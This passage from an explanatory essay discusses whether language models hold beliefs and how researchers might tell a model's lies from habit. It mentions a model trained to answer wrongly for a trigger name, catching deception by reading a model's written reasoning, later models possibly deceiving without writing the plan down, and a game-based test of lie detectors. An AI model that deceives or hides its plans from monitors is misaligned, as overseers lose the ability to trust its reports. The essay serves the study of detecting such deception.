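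A false statement can also be a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. We can distinguish habit from strategy by changing what the listener seems to think and seeing whether the speaker adjusts.

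Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could implant a belief first, but would then have to check that the model had adopted it. They could also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which is conclusive when the model states a plan to mislead someone, but later models may be able to deceive without writing the plan down.

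Another proposal tests the detector without anyone having to label statements as lies. Two equally capable players compete at a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and only one has the detector. If that player wins well over half the games, the detector probably works. The researchers would have to check that the detector wasn't just picking up some feature of the game, such as which player had been given a role that requires lying.

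### Whether people are any different

People also say different things in different settings. Juliet is egalitarian in debate but less so when she marks essays, and a defence lawyer may call her client innocent in court and guilty at home. Nobody concludes that either of them has no beliefs or is several people. We also don't know how people would respond to the pressure that Sokol and colleagues applied, because the study had no human participants.

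This is a good reply to the claim that variation alone shows that models have no beliefs. It is less helpful for deciding what a model believes in a particular conversation, or whether it is lying. In court, the lawyer remembers what she said at home, so we can say that she is hiding her opinion and hasn't changed it. A chatbot has no record of what it said in other conversations unless it has a memory that carries over. It could still be hiding something it learned in training, but its answer in another conversation can't show this as the lawyer's remark at home does.

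We also know roughly what people and animals want, which makes their behavior easier to interpret. Smith and colleagues point out that we are often unsure of a model's goals as well as its beliefs, and that a chatbot that only converses takes no actions besides talking. They hope for clearer evidence from models that write software or carry out other tasks, because their actions could contradict what they say.

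If a person had made both statements, we could repeat them to her and ask which one she stands by. We could do the same with GPT-4o by giving it the transcripts of both conversations, and it would probably say that the Earth is round. If the believer is the trained model or the assistant persona, this would be some evidence that the flat-Earth answer was a lapse. But if each conversation has its own believer, the reply would come from a third believer and would be evidence only of what that third one believes.
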